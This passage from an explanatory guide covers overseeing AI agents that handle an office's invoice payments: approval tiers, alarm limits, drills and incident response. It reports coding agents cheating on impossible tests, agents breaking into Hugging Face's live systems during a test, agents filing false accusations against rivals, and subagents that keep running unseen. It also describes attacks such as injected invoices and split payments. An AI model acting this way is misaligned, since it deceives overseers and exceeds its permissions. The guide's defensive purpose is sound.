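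If the controller needed 30 seconds to decide whether an emergency alarm required immediate action, one alarm from each of the twenty subagents would take ten minutes, which the office could set aside every hour. A shared pool of twenty alarms would take the same time, but one compromised subagent could use them all, whereas separate allowances would limit it to its own.

An attacker could still send an invoice that provokes a false emergency, then send the forged letter, hoping that the same subagent reads both. The gateway can restore the subagent's allowance once the controller has dealt with the alarm, so the subagent is without one for only a few minutes. Meanwhile, further alarms should still go into the log, trigger the usual narrow holds and add to a count on the controller's screen.

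Someone could also plant the same text in documents for all twenty subagents. The gateway would receive twenty emergency alarms with one source and could present them as a single incident. An unrelated true alarm during that burst could go to the deputy, because the controller would be busy and the subagent might have no allowance left. An attacker who could keep both people occupied all day might still delay that alarm, but payments to new accounts would stay blocked in the meantime.

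### Lessons from repeated login prompts

Attackers were exploiting approval fatigue in office logins before agents became common. Many companies use multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, often a tap on a phone notification. A criminal who has stolen the password can trigger the notification repeatedly until the employee taps "approve", either by mistake or to stop the notifications.

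*Defend your users from MFA fatigue attacks* (Weinert, 2022) reports that about 1% of users in Microsoft's studies accept a simple request on the first try. If every further prompt also had a 1% chance, a hundred prompts would succeed against 63% of users, although real people might become warier or more worn down.

Microsoft's remedy was number matching. The login screen shows a two-digit number, and the user must type it into the phone app. Someone who didn't start the login doesn't have the number. The app can also show where the login comes from and which program it is for. Weinert reports that number matching and these details together eliminated the attacks in studies with live customers. He gives no sample sizes, and Microsoft was assessing its own product. But the company later made number matching standard for these notifications, according to ITPro's *Microsoft Authenticator mandates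 number matching to counter MFA fatigue attacks*.

Number matching works because a real user has just started a login and can see the number on the login screen. When an agent starts the request, the controller has no such screen. If the agent displayed a number in its chat, the controller could copy it to the phone without examining the payment.

The office could instead ask for information that the controller can get only by doing the check. For a payment to a new account, the gateway could hide the last four digits of the account number and require the controller to phone the supplier and enter the digits the supplier reads out. Nobody appears to have tested this with agents, and it would be too slow for routine payments.

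Notifications that need no answer can also tire people. In *Understanding Users' Interaction with Login Notifications* (2022), more than 95% of participants expected services to notify them about logins, but over 90% didn't want a notification for every login. The study recommends sending them only when the service suspects something is wrong. The office's gateway could likewise put routine events in the daily summary and use the phone only for matters that need a decision.

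### What 100 approval requests cost

Suppose the office's agents make 100 approval requests a day. The controller could handle them in three ways:

| Arrangement | Controller's time | Main risks that remain |
|---|---|---|
| All on the phone, at 90 seconds each | 150 minutes | The controller's hour covers only 40 requests, so the rest wait or get a hurried approval |
| All in the team chat, at 10 seconds each | 17 minutes | An agent can answer for the controller, and ten seconds leaves little time to read |
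| In tiers: 10 on the phone at 90 seconds, 20 in batches at 20 seconds, 70 settled by policy | 22 minutes | A fraudulent payment may satisfy the policy, or the controller may overlook one in a batch |

Most of the 90 seconds per request goes to reading it rather than to authentication. *DuoLungo* (Prapty and Tsudik, 2026) measured phone approvals for logins among 2,559 people at the University of California, Irvine, over an academic year, and found that each approval added nearly eight seconds on average. At that rate, authentication for 100 approvals would take about 13 of the 150 minutes, leaving 137 for reading and thinking. An office that wants to save time should therefore reduce the number of requests a person has to read, since weaker authentication would save little.

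The same study found that 4.35% of logins failed because the user didn't complete the phone step. At a similar rate, about four requests would go unfinished each day if all 100 went to the phone, and one every two or three days if only ten did.

The 22-minute estimate may be too low. In an earlier study, the volunteers who judged the most helpful approval requests took a median of 33 seconds on each, and at that speed the tiers would take 26 minutes. If three of the ten phone requests involved new accounts, calls to the suppliers would add nine minutes, which would still leave the controller 25 minutes for alarms.

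Under the assumed fatigue curve with a capacity of 25, a reviewer would miss a fraud placed at random among 100 requests 44% of the time, compared with 1% among 30. This supports using tiers only if the frauds are among the 30 requests that reach the reviewer. If they were spread evenly over all 100, the tiers would miss about 70% of them, because policy settles the other 70 requests without human review.

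The policy therefore has to rely on conditions that a fraudster would find hard to meet. A thief who wants money usually needs the office to pay a new account, so any payment to a new account should go to the phone. The policy would still miss an established supplier that slightly inflated its invoices, or a criminal who spent a year becoming an established supplier. Random checks of settled payments would catch some of these.

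Purchase orders give the policy a stronger basis. In Sambrook and Sovio's *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (2026), an operator registered the exact document an agent should sign, and did so before the agent read any outside material. The system then signed that document without asking anyone and refused any other. Across 144 attempted attacks, 18% succeeded without the protections and none with them. Sambrook and Sovio suggest fixing a payment's amount and recipient in the same way, before the agent reads the invoice.

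In the office, a buyer's order can serve this purpose. If an invoice matches the order, the delivery record and the supplier's established account, the gateway can pay it once without asking anyone. Text in the invoice can't change an order that someone entered two weeks earlier. An electricity bill has no such order, so it would go into a batch. Sambrook and Sovio's system likewise sends every request without an earlier commitment to a human.

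A language model is a poor substitute for such a rule. The researchers tested one that compared each signing request with the user's instructions. It reliably stopped the agent from signing a file with an unrelated name, but it blocked no requests in 60 trials when the attacker chose a name that resembled the right one.

The policy also has to settle requests rather than pass them on. In Yan's study, participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 standing rules, so most decisions came back to them later. They took 129 seconds on average, including the time spent setting the rules, while people who approved every action took 142. That difference could be due to chance. If the office's policy settled only 40 requests and 30 more went into the batches, the controller would need 32 minutes instead of 22.

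An attacker who learns the policy's limits may split a large payment into smaller ones. In Kodathala and colleagues' simulation, an agent trying to move $500 in payments of $50 always succeeded when the gateway judged each payment separately, but never when the gateway required fresh approval after five actions or $200 within ten minutes. Legitimate payments would also reach that limit on a busy morning, so the office should base the limit on its own records.

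### Cheap reporting and costly authorisation

Reports and approvals should require different amounts of effort because mistakes in them have different consequences. A false report can waste three minutes or delay a change to a supplier's details, and the office can reverse most of its effects. A wrongly approved payment may be impossible to recover. An agent should be able to report a problem with almost no effort, but releasing money to a new account should require a registered device, a careful reading and a phone call.

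Experiments suggest that some programming agents cheat more when they have no usable way to flag a problem to a human. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave models tasks whose automatic tests contradicted the instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. On one set of tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time and o3 49%. When the models could instead write a short phrase that flagged the task for a human and ended the work, the rates fell to 9% and 12%. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1, and it slightly reduced performance on ordinary tasks.

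*Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (Gomez, 2026) tested eight newer models on nine programming problems with faulty tests. Without a reporting tool or a written rule against cheating, the models cheated in 23.6% of runs. The tool alone reduced this to 15.0%, the rule alone to 9.7%, and both together to 5.3%. Using both had no detectable effect on cost or on how many problems the models solved.

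The tool didn't help every model. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash cheated more often with the tool alone than with neither, and improved only when it had both. Across all conditions, models mentioned a fault in their visible reasoning or code comments in 44% of runs, but in their submitted answers in only 12%. An office should therefore tell its subagents when to report and that reporting is an acceptable way to finish a task. Otherwise, a subagent that can't match an invoice to an order might choose the closest order.

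Gomez connects this with a real intrusion. In an internal security test at OpenAI, agents were given some tasks that were impossible as configured. Instead of reporting the faults, they looked for workarounds and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's review listed difficult tasks "without a safe exit" among the causes.

If agents can report problems easily, they may send too many reports. Of the 154 reports that Gomez's models filed, 153 correctly identified the fault, but every problem in those runs contained one. The experiment therefore can't show how many false reports the models would send about the thousands of sound invoices an office receives. It also involved only single agents and no attacker.

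The office should let subagents file as many reports as they like but limit how many interrupt the controller. Making reports laborious wouldn't stop a compromised subagent, which can fill in a long form in seconds, and an honest one might skip the form and guess. Storing a thousand reports costs almost nothing, and a program can merge them, compare them with the office's records and pass on the few that meet the conditions for an interruption. A true report that met none of those conditions might sit in the log until someone reviewed a sample. The office accepts that delay so that it hears about problems that subagents would be discouraged from reporting if filing took more work.

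Agents may also file false reports against each other. Gomez cites experiments by Ye and Steinhardt in which misaligned agents did this to eliminate competitors. One subagent's accusation should therefore not be enough to shut down another. The gateway can hold the accused subagent's payment requests for a few minutes while someone checks the accusation, but it should still let that subagent raise an alarm.

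## Testing the channel and responding to abuse

The invoice office now has caps, tiers, a call-back rule and a registered phone, but it has only assumed that people will use them well. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, recommends judging human oversight by whether people detect problems, how well and quickly they intervene, how much mental effort this takes, and how fully the system recovers. The office can't establish any of these just by having an approval button.

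According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most work on overseeing AI is either conceptual or uses artificial tasks. The office therefore can't simply compare itself with published results and has to measure its own channel, comparing each quarter with earlier ones.

### Six measures

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms that prove true | True alarms as a share of all resolved alarms | It also rises when a stricter check discards true alarms |
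| Time to verify | Minutes from an alarm's arrival to the result of the independent check | An average can hide a check that finished after the payment left |
| Planted bad requests refused | Refusals as a share of the bad requests the office planted | Easy plants raise it |
| Legitimate requests wrongly refused | Refusals as a share of all legitimate requests | A wrong refusal may go unnoticed unless a supplier complains |
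| Review time against complexity | Seconds spent on complex requests compared with simple ones | An open card doesn't prove that anyone is reading it |
| Going around the channel | Payments with no matching approval in the gateway, as a share of all payments | It misses decisions that people make in the corridor and enter later |

The rate at which a controller refuses planted requests should be read alongside the rate at which they wrongly refuse genuine ones, because a controller who refused everything would catch every planted request. A colleague can find wrong refusals by judging a sample of refused requests again without time pressure. Reid and colleagues suggest the same method for past decisions in general. Comparing the new judgments with the original ones shows what reviewers miss under a normal workload.

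Some of these figures will be rough. With the independent check in place, the controller would receive about 42 alarms a quarter, and about 11 would be true. That is 26%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 41%, so a fall to 20% in the next quarter would be little evidence of a real change.

The office can compare its bank statements with the gateway's records to see how often people bypass the channel. It should also count standing permissions, though a higher count doesn't necessarily mean less oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites measurements by Anthropic suggesting that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt their agents more often. A controller who grants more permissions but never interrupts the agents is a greater concern.

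### Warning signs in a reviewer's behaviour

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing agents wears away the attention and skill that oversight requires. They list several signs that this is happening:

| Sign | What the office would look for | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or complex requests take no longer than simple ones | Research on AI-assisted decisions |
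| Overrides | The controller disagrees with agents less often over time or as requests become more complex | Research on repeated alerts in clinical software |
| Missed canaries | The controller approves errors that the office planted | Research on airport baggage screening |
| Evidence-seeking | The controller stops asking for more information when the stakes rise | None; a new proposal |
| Style and fatigue | Agents' messages become more confident or easier to skim as the controller tires | None; a new proposal |

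The paper is a position paper and reports no experiments, so its support for the first three signs comes from other kinds of work. An office that adopts any of these signs for approving agents' requests will be testing for itself whether they work there.

Planted errors are the most useful of these because they can explain changes in the others. Suppose the controller used to refuse 5% of requests and now refuses 2%. If the controller still catches 19 of 20 planted errors, the agents have probably improved, but if the controller catches only 12, the controller has probably stopped looking closely.

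Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that people may learn to satisfy the measure. For example, a controller who knows that quick approvals attract attention can leave a card open while doing something else. The office should use the results to adjust workloads and redesign cards, and keep them out of performance reviews. When a reviewer misses a planted error, the paper suggests a break, a change of task or retraining.

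### A drill for the invoice office

The office manager tells everyone that drills will take place, what they cover and that nobody's job depends on the results, but not when they will happen. The drills cover four situations:

| Situation | What people receive | Success |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm | A report that criminals control a test supplier's email account, citing a harmless letter | The controller keeps the hold narrow, checks the claim and sends a retraction to everyone who received the alarm |
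| Misdescribed request | A payment that the agent describes as going to the usual account, while the gateway's card shows a new one | The controller refuses it or calls the number on file |
| Impostor controller | A chat message in the controller's name releasing a payment, then a call asking the manager to register a new phone | The gateway accepts only the registered phone, and the manager follows the recovery procedure |
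| True alarm during a flood | Forty false alarms and one accurate report of a forged letter made for the drill | The controller or deputy accepts the accurate alarm within ten minutes |

A test subagent can send the drill's messages, so the drill doesn't need working injected content. The subagent uses a new identifier each time so that the controller doesn't learn to recognise it. The suppliers are fictitious, and the manager enters them in the records weeks before the drill, with telephone numbers that reach its organisers. The gateway's card must stay accurate, because falsifying it would teach the controller to distrust the one description they should rely on.

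To keep the drill harmless, the gateway holds a hidden list of drill requests and refuses to carry out any payment on it, even if the controller approves the payment. The list must never suppress an alarm, or an attacker could hide a real alarm by adding it to the list. Drill messages must stay inside the office, since Hawaii's false missile alert began with a drill. During the flood, a second person watches the real queue.

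People should treat every message as real, so the gateway identifies a message as a drill only after they have responded. Otherwise a controller might dismiss a real fraud as another test.

The drill should also leave the office's normal defences switched on. In the trial described in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues), a hospital system had to create exceptions in its email filters to let fake phishing emails through. Because of mistakes in those exceptions, the filters quarantined nearly all the test emails for one group in each of two months. Google's *On Fire Drills and Phishing Tests* (2024) points to a worse risk, that someone forgets to remove such exceptions and an attacker uses them.

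### What twenty trials can establish

Suppose the controller handles 20 planted requests without a mistake. The highest failure rate $p$ that is still consistent with this result at 95% confidence satisfies

$$(1-p)^{20}=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/20}\approx 0.14$$

A controller who failed 14% of the time would still have a 5% chance of getting through 20 trials without a mistake. At that failure rate, an attacker who made five attempts would have a 53% chance of succeeding at least once.

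If the 20 trials included five of each situation, the result for any one situation would be much weaker, because five successes out of five are consistent with a failure rate of up to 45%. The office would need 59 trials without a failure to bring that limit below 5%, and 299 to bring it below 1%. At one planted request a week, 59 trials would take more than a year.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and as difficult as real attacks. Twenty similar requests sent to the same controller in one week provide less information than the formula implies. Spreading the requests over different hours, people and types of request would help.

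Showing improvement is even harder. If drills cut the failure rate from 20% to 10%, the office would need about 200 trials before the drills and 200 after them for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Ho and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 2,095 people in each group to detect a five-point difference reliably.

These limits apply to people and language models because their responses vary. Ordinary software should give the same answer each time, so one test can establish whether the gateway rejects a particular altered payment. If the manager registers an impostor's phone on the first attempt, that single failure is also enough to show a weakness that needs repair.

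### Whether drills improve behaviour

Many companies send their staff simulated phishing emails and show a training page to anyone who clicks. Early studies of this training were encouraging. *Sixteen Years of Phishing User Studies* (2021) lists one from 2008 in which 311 people performed better a week later, and one from 2009 in which 515 people retained what they had learned after two weeks.

In *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025) followed more than 1,300 employees of a European group of companies through 2024. Anyone who failed a test had to complete a short course before resuming work. The failure rate fell from 8.5% in January to an average of 4.2% in the last quarter.

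The study had no untrained comparison group, and the emails varied in difficulty, deceiving between 0% and 36% of recipients. A change in the mix of emails could explain some of the fall. About 70% of people who failed once did not fail again, which the researchers also credit to the training. But at the average failure rate of 5.1%, someone with five tests left would have a 77% chance of not failing again even if they had learned nothing.

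Ho and colleagues randomly assigned 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health to one of four kinds of training or to none. Over eight months, the trained groups failed only 1.7 percentage points less often than the untrained group. The choice of email mattered far more. Average failure rates ranged from 1.8% for a fake password notice to 30.8% for a fake change in holiday policy.

One reason may be that few people studied the material. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and people completed only 24% of them. People who completed an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to fail later than those who received one but didn't finish it, though people who finish may already be more careful.

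Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, found that training had no significant effect on clicks or reports among 12,511 employees of a financial technology firm. The untrained group had only 462 people, so the study could easily have missed a benefit as small as 1.7 points. An earlier poster by the same researchers, *Does Phishing Training Work?* (2025), attributed a 37% increase in reporting to interactive training, but the full paper did not confirm this.

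Drills may even do harm. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) analysed 17 campaigns covering 19,341 university employees. People who had clicked on one test clicked on the next one 20% of the time, compared with 9% for everyone else. Most of that gap reflected lasting differences between people. But clicking and seeing the training page still seemed to raise the chance of another click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points, perhaps because people learned that a mistake had no consequences.

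The effect largely disappeared when the page explicitly encouraged people to report suspicious messages, or appealed to emotion or simple rules of thumb. It was slightly worse when the page marked up the warning signs in the email. This was not a randomised trial, so the estimates depend on how well the statistical model accounts for differences between people.

Surprise tests can also discourage people from reporting. *Phishing attacks*, guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warns that employees who fear for their jobs won't report mistakes. CREST, a British security research centre, notes that nobody has directly tested some of the claims that such tests damage trust. Google prefers openly labelled drills in which people practise reporting, with measures such as the time to the first report.

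An early report can protect others even if training does little for each person. Rozema and Davis found that in 36% to 55% of the combinations of email and group they examined, someone reported the email before anyone clicked on it. The invoice office could measure how soon someone reports a forged letter, and whether the warning reaches the controller before the payment goes out.

On balance, unannounced drills measure behaviour well but are a weak way to change it. HAT-Lab's participants said they would be more careful, but nobody tested whether they were. The office should use unannounced drills to find weaknesses, then fix them in the gateway where it can. Announced practice makes more sense for steps people must carry out themselves, such as sending a retraction. None of these studies involved people who approve agents' requests, so the office may see different results.

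Some parts of a response, such as replacing every key, are too disruptive to practise on a working day. In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that works with US intelligence agencies, offers a 60-minute role-play in which people make decisions about a fictional AI system that has gone wrong. An office could run a similar role-play using its own incident procedure.

### When someone has abused the channel

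Suppose at 14:10 the controller finds a £9,600 payment they don't remember approving, although the signature came from their registered phone. The office should act before it knows whether the fault lies in the phone, the gateway or the controller's memory.

The gateway holds every unpaid item approved on the suspect phone and cancels any standing permissions set there. Payments don't leave until 16:00, so the hold doesn't delay any yet. The deputy can approve urgent payments again on another device, and the manager asks the bank to recall any suspicious payment that has already left. In May 2026, security agencies from five countries recommended prioritising "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" when deploying agents, in guidance quoted by the technology company TinyFish.

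The controller and the deputy must each be able to start this hold alone. Reid and colleagues recommend giving reviewers the authority to stop agents, withdraw their tools and reverse actions that haven't yet taken effect. Without that authority, a reviewer who notices an attack can only refuse the next request.

The deputy warns staff in person or calls them from a printed list, because the attacker may be reading the team chat. The warning is written in advance: "Don't act on approvals from the controller's phone. Report anything odd to the deputy on the printed number." An attacker could imitate this warning, so the deputy should use it only to ask people to stop and check, never to request a payment or a code.

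The office can close the approval channel during an incident, but it must keep the alarm channel open. Otherwise, an attacker could cause a small incident to hide a larger fraud. If the gateway itself is suspect, the deputy reads the signed copies of alarms directly from the log. Staff can use the printed number. If the office has to stop the subagents, they won't send new alarms, so clerks should read the most urgent documents themselves.

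**Replacing the keys.** Someone first copies the logs and the agents' stored notes, since restarting an agent may erase evidence. The office then stops the agents, revokes the old keys and issues new ones. Reid and colleagues describe subagents that keep running unseen after the agent that started them has ended, so stopping the orchestrator may not be enough. The office must also confirm that the key issuer has not been compromised, or the attacker could receive the new keys too. The controller registers a new phone in person, as in the recovery procedure.

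**An investigator can trace what the subagent had read.** The provenance record lists the documents that could have misled the subagent that requested the payment. If there are 100, the investigator can give half of them to an isolated copy with no working tools, see whether it makes the same request, and keep halving whichever group produces it. This would take about seven rounds if the copy behaved consistently, but models vary, so each round may need several runs. The investigator then looks for other subagents that read the same document or notes based on it. The restarted agents must not receive those notes, because they could repeat the mistake with new keys.

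The search may find no single cause. Reid and colleagues describe failures that arise from many actions that each looked reasonable. They also suggest having reviewers practise by reconstructing completed tasks from the logs, and measuring the reviewers' accuracy, the time they take and which handoffs they miss.

The office should review earlier approvals, going back to the last time it knows the route was sound. If that was 20 working days ago, there are 2,000 requests to consider, and reading them all at 33 seconds each would take more than 18 hours. The 60 that involved new accounts should come first, and calling all their suppliers would take about three hours. Someone other than the original approver should review the requests and decide on each before seeing the original decision. A random sample of the requests that didn't involve new accounts can show whether the review needs to go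 further.

**Reopening with a stated change.** The manager tells everyone what happened, what has changed and when they can rely on the channel again. The notice might say that the controller has a new phone and that payments to new accounts will need two people for the next month. If the investigator hasn't found the cause, the channel should reopen with lower limits. Before the channel reopens, the office should repeat the attack as a harmless test to confirm that the change stops it.

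In a workshop programme published by NIST (2026), Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services describes the standard four phases of incident response: preparation; detection and analysis; containment and recovery; and a review afterwards. He argues that each phase needs rethinking when the target is an autonomous agent. In the invoice office, preparation means that the printed list, the spare phone and the authority to stop payments are in place before 14:10.
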